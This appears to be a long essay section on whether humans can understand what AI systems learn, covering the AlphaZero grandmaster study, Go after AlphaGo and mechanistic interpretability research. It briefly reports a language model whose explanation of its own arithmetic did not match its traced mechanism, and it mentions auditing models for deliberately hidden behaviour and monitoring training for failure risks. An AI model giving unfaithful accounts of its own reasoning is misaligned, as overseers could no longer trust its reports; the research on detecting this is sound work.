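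Chunks can contain smaller chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of writing, where strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up phrases and paragraphs. If every chunk held four smaller ones, five levels would cover 1,024 basic items. But a person has to learn the chunks first, and sometimes recalls only part of one. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which people tended to recall less as lists got longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same.

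Often people don't need to consider all the variables together. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that the total number of variables is a misleading measure of how hard a system is to control, because people usually decide about one input at a time. Some AI researchers have nevertheless used Halford's result as a design rule. *An alternative to the black box* limits a program's job-scheduling rules to four variables so that people can understand them. Short rules are easier to follow, but people can follow longer ones too if they can take the questions in order.

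Size alone therefore does not put a network beyond human understanding, even for people now alive, if its learned mechanism divides into parts that a person can study separately. For example, the five circles in the network that adds on a 113-hour clock all do the same job, so someone who understands one understands them all.

Hsu's worry would be justified if a mechanism contained, say, 30 on-off variables that all changed each other's effects and could not be usefully grouped. A full table of their combinations would have about a billion rows, far too many for anybody to take in. A slightly better working memory would not help much, because someone who could handle six variables instead of four would still be far short of 30.

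### What four chess champions learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. Been Kim, a researcher at the company, wants people to learn from such systems. She and her colleagues look inside networks for ideas that people don't have yet, whereas most interpretability research looks for ideas people already have.

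In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to teach concepts from AlphaZero to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles.

The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything new. They fed positions from its games and from human games into the network and estimated how many independent patterns of activity each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence that AlphaZero's games contain new ideas, since an extra pattern may not be a useful chess idea.

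Next they extracted possible concepts. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a list of numbers, v, with one number for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each neuron's output by its number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found v as follows:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Any idea behind the disagreement had probably appeared late in training.
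2. For each position, they took the best continuation that AlphaZero's search had found and some worse ones that it had also explored.
3. They looked for a v that gave the best continuation a higher score than the worse ones at every step. If z⁺ is the layer's activity in the best continuation and z⁻ its activity in a worse one, v·z⁺ should be higher than v·z⁻. For plans that work by avoiding something, it should be lower.
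4. Of the lists that met these conditions, they chose one that relied on few neurons.

Some of the concepts were already familiar, and others applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

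To test novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept vector from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 10,000 initial concepts, about 175 would have passed both tests.

Each grandmaster then worked on a different set of three or four of these concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers decided at random which puzzles came first and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

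| Grandmaster | Correct before training | Correct after training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The bishop takes two moves to get there instead of one, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two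 of four new ones afterwards.

### How much the chess study shows

All four players improved, but the experiment was very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If training had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these results. With an error of 0.32, the average gain would still be statistically significant by the conventional standard, but much less clearly so.

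The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games between the two tests, so the players may only have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who already look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

Better scores also do not establish that the players fully understood the concepts. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they followed many of the plans, and one clearly explained what a particular move achieved. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so the players may have learned to apply an idea that nobody has put into words.

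In a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the same researchers wrote that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for concepts that passed the teachability test, and even then scores did not rise on five of the 13. It provides little evidence about the concepts the researchers rejected. Some of those were probably useless or already familiar, but others may have been good ideas that are hard to teach. The method would also miss any concept that a single list of numbers cannot represent.

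Even if the grandmasters had learned every chess idea the study tried to teach them, they would not have known how the network computes its moves. But the study does count against premise 3, because DeepMind built AlphaZero without knowing these ideas.

### An idea that is hard to find but easy to learn

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that did have a comparison group. The researchers paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves around a network of linked dots. Some links took points away and others added up to 400. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because the links that lost points led to the 400-point links. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few of them to discover this strategy. A learning program that practised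 on 1,000 networks discovered it in less than five minutes.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of the program. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then solved new networks alone.

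Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy. In all 15 mixed groups, people learned it from the programs, and in nine of those groups some people in every later generation used it. Nobody had explained it to them, but in each of these generations between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in the mixed groups described it in writing. The mixed groups' lead over the human-only groups shrank from about 400 points in the second generation to about 230 in the fifth.

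So people may easily learn an idea that they would almost never discover. Hsu's argument depends on machine intelligence being hard for people to understand, which does not follow from the difficulty of discovering how it works. But Brinkmann and colleagues chose a strategy that fits into one sentence. They contrast it with AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Scientists use AlphaFold as a tool, but it has not yet given them new intuitions about proteins.

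### Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have had years to learn from machines. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that broke long-standing traditions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more novel moves, which may explain part of the improvement.

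A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better training or greater interest in the game. *Computers and chess masters* describes two findings that make the programs a more likely cause. In one study, the quality of play changed little until a strong program became free to use in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in under two years. In another, players with access to such a program improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but this comparison is still better evidence than the trend alone.

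It is harder to tell how much the players understood. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have matched a superhuman program's much more often since 2017. Players can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work, and copying them raises a player's score when a similar program rates the moves. New moves do not necessarily show understanding either, because a move copied from a machine can also be new to human play.

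People are still far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has gone above 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of the program's advantage comes from calculating more moves than a person can, so the gap does not measure how much of its play people cannot understand.

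### Testing for understanding

Kim and other researchers have proposed more direct tests. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), they imagine a language model that teaches somebody a superhuman chess concept with examples and quizzes. The learner then predicts whether the concept applies to new positions. This would test knowledge of the concept itself, whereas the grandmasters only had to find a good move. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes testing whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before.

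So far, language models are not reliable teachers of this kind. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested how well eight of them could explain the moves of a strong chess program. An explanation passed if its ideas could be used to tell good positions from bad ones in continuations the model had not seen. The explanations often relied on surface features of the position instead of ideas that carried over. The paper also presents a method for finding more general ideas, but even an explanation that passes the test may not match the program's own reasoning.

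Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because AlphaZero can supply any number of puzzles with answers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, who points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A knack for finding the right answer would also not be enough, because scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. He hopes other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable chunks.

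## Experiments on machines: how far trained networks have been explained

Researchers who try to explain a trained network usually can't check their explanation against a known correct one, so a plausible but wrong explanation can look much like a correct one. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a computer chip that engineers already understood.

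### A machine with a known answer

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed it and rebuilt its wiring in software, so Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 of its tiny switches, called transistors, at every moment. Nobody can do that with the neurons in a human brain. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

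In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started, much as neurologists learn about a brain area from patients who have lost it. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Each transistor does a small step, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. Donkey Kong happened to need some steps that the other games did not, so someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that the transistors doing those steps were "Donkey Kong transistors".

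The other methods also found patterns. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness. Averaging the activity across a region of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. Using a statistical method to reduce thousands of signals to a few revealed the chip's internal clock and the times when the chip read from or wrote to memory.

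None of this explained how the chip works. Engineers describe the 6502 in levels: transistors make up logic gates, gates make up parts that add or store numbers, and those parts carry out the instructions in a program. The methods did not recover these levels, even with perfect recordings.

People designed the 6502, so its workings must be within the limits of human intelligence, even for people now alive. The failure came from the methods, and partly from using only three games. A researcher who could write her own short test programs would learn much more. AI researchers have that advantage, since they can give a network any input and change any weight. But a description of a system's parts can leave its behavior unexplained. Someone could know that each of the chip's 3,510 transistors switches a current on or off without having any idea how the chip runs a game.

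### The 113-hour clock in numbers

Nanda and colleagues' network is still one of the most completely explained networks. It adds numbers on a 113-hour clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113). To do this, it places each number at an angle on each of five circles and adds the angles.

On the first circle, where k is 14, each hour is a turn of 360 × 14 ÷ 113, or about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out complete revolutions, 60 of these turns end at 156.1 degrees and 70 end at 242.1 degrees. The network has only the cosines and sines of these angles, and the trigonometric identity combines them:

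cos(156.1° + 242.1°) = (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786

The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is one revolution plus 38.2 degrees. Seventeen turns also end at 38.2 degrees, an angle whose cosine is 0.786. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because going round the circle has the same effect.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by how closely its angle matches the sum. These are the scores for the correct answer and two wrong ones:

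| Circle (k) | 17 (correct) | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

On the first circle, 25 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 17, but it scores far lower on the second and fifth. If all five circles count equally, which is a simplification, the highest-scoring of the 112 wrong answers are 33 and 1, each with about half the score of 17.

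Nanda and colleagues found that deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. They also found that for 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. They then used their account to explain the network's sudden late jump from memorising to adding correctly, which the account had not been fitted to. At many points during training, they measured how well the network did on new sums using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them.

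The jump was the end of a gradual process. The network memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 or so, the circles formed, but the score on new sums hardly changed. Finally weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers, and the score rose sharply. Researchers would have been unlikely to discover this with a wrong account of the mechanism.

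Researchers cannot assume that a similar network works the same way, because some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used the pizza method. Modular addition is also unusually easy to explain, because it has few possible inputs and mathematicians have known the identity for centuries. Nobody has such a formula for most of what a language model does.

### Tracing a language model's steps

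A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates each new token using what may be billions of weights. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to follow this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The researchers first trained a second network to imitate parts of the model in a more readable form. It had 30 million features in place of neurons, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which, and removed the minor ones. They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

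When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, one path estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's output described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, which didn't match the mechanism they had traced.

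Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure does not measure how much of the model they understood. Even the successful graphs left out much of the calculation, partly because the second network did not imitate the first perfectly. The method also took as given how the model moved information between words, and did not explain why the model moved it that way. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

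This family of tools has a serious problem, which is that they imitate a network's activity imperfectly. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activity in just one layer with the rewritten version usually reduces a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Even a perfect explanation of the features would therefore explain a much worse model than the original.

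### Networks built to be readable

In work on sparse circuits published in November 2025, OpenAI changed the training itself. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI trained models on computer code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

The researchers then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They could follow every step of the quotation mark circuit. One part detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention step, which copies information from one position in the text to another, copies the opening mark's type to the end, and the model writes a matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers disabled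 the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The models were also small, and their tasks were far simpler than those people give commercial systems.

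The sparse models suggest that U, the ability needed to understand the machine, depends partly on the recipe used to build the machine, and that builders can lower it by spending more. Premise 2 instead treats U as a fact about machine intelligence in general. A company that has to compete on price is unlikely to spend a hundred times more, but then the obstacle is money rather than the limits of human intelligence.

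### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A network may contain a circuit that a person could follow but nobody can find. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible groups of neurons, too many for anyone to check. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a better method could always avoid checking every group.

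They proved that many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, have no fast method that works on every network, assuming that P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe. Several remain hard even if an approximate answer will do.

A less ambitious version is easy. One can remove neurons from the whole network one at a time until the behaviour stops, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. It may also contain many useless ones, so it could be far too big for a person to follow.

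These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier, as the clock network was. Finding the shortest delivery route is hard in the same sense, but companies plan routes every day because real road maps are not the worst case and a good route is usually enough. Like Legg's theorems, the proofs also apply to people with edited genes, although such people might have better hunches about where to look.

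### When only the recipe is short

Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect that many networks have no short explanation. They think that to understand something, a person needs a description compact enough to work with. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object has to contain facts about what each one looks like. Those facts came from the data, and there is no obvious reason they should follow from a few principles.

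Engineers can shrink networks, but not enough for a person to understand them weight by weight. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han and colleagues cut an image network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. A person reading one weight a second for eight hours a day would need nearly eight months to read them all.

The recipe for training a network, by contrast, fits on a few pages. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest trying to understand how a network learns. They propose the same for neuroscience, where researchers might explain the brain by its learning rules and development instead of its finished wiring. But the weights of a large language model also depend on trillions of tokens of data, which a short recipe cannot contain.

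If Lillicrap and Kording are right, premise 2 may be true of the learned mechanism but false of the recipe. The conclusion would then not follow, because premise 3 is most plausible for the recipe, which a builder has to choose. However, a short recipe does not explain why it works, and they do not prove that the weights have no short description. A 2026 essay argued that researchers had been too pessimistic about the weights.

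### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

The essay reopened an old question about Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had examined the network neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020) and found much of it surprisingly easy to understand. They could see it build a circle detector from curves, or a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

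Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation was superposition. A network with 100 neurons might need to represent 1,000 things. It could use a different combination of neurons for each thing, and the combinations would rarely interfere as long as only a few things appeared at once. Each neuron would then belong to many unrelated combinations, so studying it alone would reveal little. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these combinations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they could split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings, which fits the superposition account.

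Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) dates it to 15 October.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* describes how Cammarata re-examined the cat and car neuron. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers often have a computer generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Because the network had been trained on many cats and dogs, these images tended to show whiskers and fur whatever the neuron was for. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to what happens with real photographs, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. They concluded that it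 detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

In a second famous case, a car detector passed its signal to a group of dog neurons, so the network seemed to be storing information about cars in neurons that detect dogs. According to Leiphone, the new analysis found that these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. They pass their signal to both the car circuit and the dog circuit.

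Explanations of this kind need testing, because somebody who is free to choose any shape or viewpoint can often find something that two objects have in common. The V-shape account would be much stronger if people could use it to predict how the neuron responds to new images. Cammarata also has evidence that does not depend on reinterpreting old examples:

- He retrained Inception with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, and now 99 to 100 per cent were. This held across a 300-fold range of sizes.
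- Leiphone reports that he also squeezed a layer of 480 neurons down to ten and trained the network again. Superposition predicts that a network so short of neurons will pack unrelated things together. Instead, each of the ten had a clear but broader job. One, for example, took over from ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

The squeezed layer mostly dealt with curves, which are easy to merge into broader groups. A layer that had to represent unrelated things, such as trumpets and tax forms, would be a harder test. Even so, the retraining result suggests that part of the old network's apparent tangle came from a flawed recipe, and that people removed it while trying to improve performance.

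### Auditing a language model's neurons

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he calls each direction a pole. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

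He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job and develops new ones from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata says it changes with how many weak responses he includes. For example, one neuron's strong responses all concerned the Titanic, while its weaker ones also concerned other voyages and steam engines. He warns against treating the number as precise. In his closer checks, which used small samples, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

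The essay caused excitement well beyond the field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who praised it, according to *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing partnering with Goodfire or buying it, so neither company is a neutral judge.

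Other researchers were much less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the clock network, found it interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

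Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts parts whose job a person can name, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. A person can name the job of every transistor in the 6502 chip, yet Jonas and Kording still could not recover how the chip worked. The comparison is not exact, since neurons that detect the Titanic are far more informative than on-off switches. But a list of what the neurons detect still leaves out how the model combines them to write a proof or plan a journey. Cammarata accepts that the finding is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

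Language models also have attention layers, so explaining the neurons would not explain the whole model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools, with a different one for attention than for neurons, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Thinking in Silico*.

### Tests since the essay

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published firmer tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of these for each token. At each step they switched off the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

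They then had AI agents investigate individual neurons and write short descriptions of what each one does. A second AI model used the descriptions in three tests:

- It judged whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or not, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activity token by token in places where the neuron responds strongly. Switching a neuron off makes the model worse, and putting in the predicted activity repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
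- It wrote new passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. The third is more impressive, because the judge had to use the description to make something new. All three pass Feynman's test for single neurons, because they predict what a neuron will do without running the network. But scores for single neurons do not show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once. Small errors could add up, as they do when a sparse autoencoder replaces a whole layer.

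*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides supporting evidence. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. In one model, the same neuron added "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts did depend on many neurons together, but those neurons mostly stood for things related to the fact.

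*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) bears more directly on the limits of human intelligence. Tigges and colleagues had used only one model to measure how many neurons matter, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though these were a smaller share of their total.

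| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. A person who spent one second on each neuron would take about ten eight-hour days to explain that token. But thousands of neurons may do the same job, and a person could then treat them as one chunk. Nobody has shown how far such grouping can go in a large model.

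The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the critic testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text might fail there. The reports of a V-shape detector or a "John" neuron would then be correct for the data studied but of little use for predicting the behaviour people most want to know about.

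### A human limit, weak tools or too little labour?

Weak tools have caused several of the known failures. They kept Jonas and Kording from explaining a chip that people had designed, made the multiplying networks look messy until 2026, and, if Cammarata is right, made whiskers appear on a V-shape detector. This record is biased, though, because we learn that a tool was at fault only when a better one succeeds. If the cause were a limit of human intelligence, the problem would remain unsolved.

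A shortage of labour has also limited this work. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If an expert needed ten minutes to investigate each one, the job would take more than 100 years of full-time work. A thousand experts could do it in a few weeks, though a newer model would probably be released before they had checked each other's results, and nobody has hired that many experts to explain one model.

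To find a human limit, researchers would have to remove both of these obstacles. They could give people a complete and correct account of some mechanism, plenty of time, and good software for exploring it, then ask them to predict what the network does. If people still failed, the account might be more than a human mind can grasp. Hsu's argument predicts that abler people would do better at this, and that people abler than anyone now alive would do better still. None of these experiments compared researchers of different ability, so they provide no direct evidence for or against his remedy.

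### What changes when AI does the work

Much of the work of explaining networks is now automated. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), the OpenAI project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The project then tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activity. Only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 wrote each description after a single look at examples, whereas later systems investigate further. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues use several AI agents to explain neurons with more than one meaning, which earlier single-pass methods handled badly. Tigges and colleagues used agents that run experiments to check their descriptions.

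A person can often use the results without understanding the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple search to pick out neurons that looked relevant to a given kind of harmful text. These neurons usually detected such text better than a keyword search but less well than programs trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

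The next limit is how much a person can read and remember. If each of Gemma's 1.3 million neurons had a 20-word description, one person could read them all in about seven months, but by the end she would have forgotten most of them and would still know little about how the neurons work together. People look things up in encyclopaedias rather than memorise them, and may have to treat large models the same way. AI agents could also write summaries at several levels, from single neurons to the broad stages of a calculation, like the levels engineers use for the 6502. Someone would have to check that the summaries were accurate, but she could do this without trusting the agents, by using a summary to predict the model's behaviour in new cases.

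The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, wants to do without the human reader. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the center's goal as learning more about a network's outputs from its weights than anyone could by running it on random inputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a one in a thousand chance of catching it, but an estimate based on the model's mechanism might reveal the danger without a single example.

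*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which one program would monitor a model during training, detect new structure as it forms, and pass it to a second program that estimates how often the model will fail. The researchers would have to understand the method, but nobody would need to understand the structure it found. This would meet Feynman's test. U would then be the ability needed to design the estimating program, which could be much lower than the ability needed to understand the model itself. So far, ARC has made progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers.

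## The historical record: how much understanding went into building AI

Long before anyone had built a machine they did not understand, computer scientists expected to do so. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Premise 3, which says that people cannot build such a machine without understanding it, looks weak if this has been true of AI's builders ever since. But a builder who knows nothing about the mechanism a machine has learned may still know a lot about how to train it, and Turing expected that knowledge to matter.

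### Turing's child machine

Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day without mistakes would take fifty years to fill the storage, so he thought a faster method was desirable.

Turing's quicker method was to write a simple program that could learn, like the mind of a child, and then educate it. He did not expect the first attempt to be good, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but he thought it would be faster because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". In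 this plan, understanding speeds up the search for a good child machine, even though nobody understands what the machine has learned.

Turing taught a machine a few things with rewards and punishments, though he admitted that his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that rewards and punishments alone teach slowly, because the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a whole poem by guessing, with a punishment for every wrong guess, would be punished many times.

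### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Like Hsu, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worried about the limits of human intelligence. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) pointed out that few people score above 150 on IQ tests and none above 200, and concluded that human intellect is as limited as human muscle. Hsu's answer is to produce abler people, but Ashby thought that kind of solution was wrong and compared it to Roman engineers breeding stronger slaves. The real advance came with the steam engine, whose operator supplies a little power and controls a great deal. Ashby wanted a machine that did the same for intelligence.

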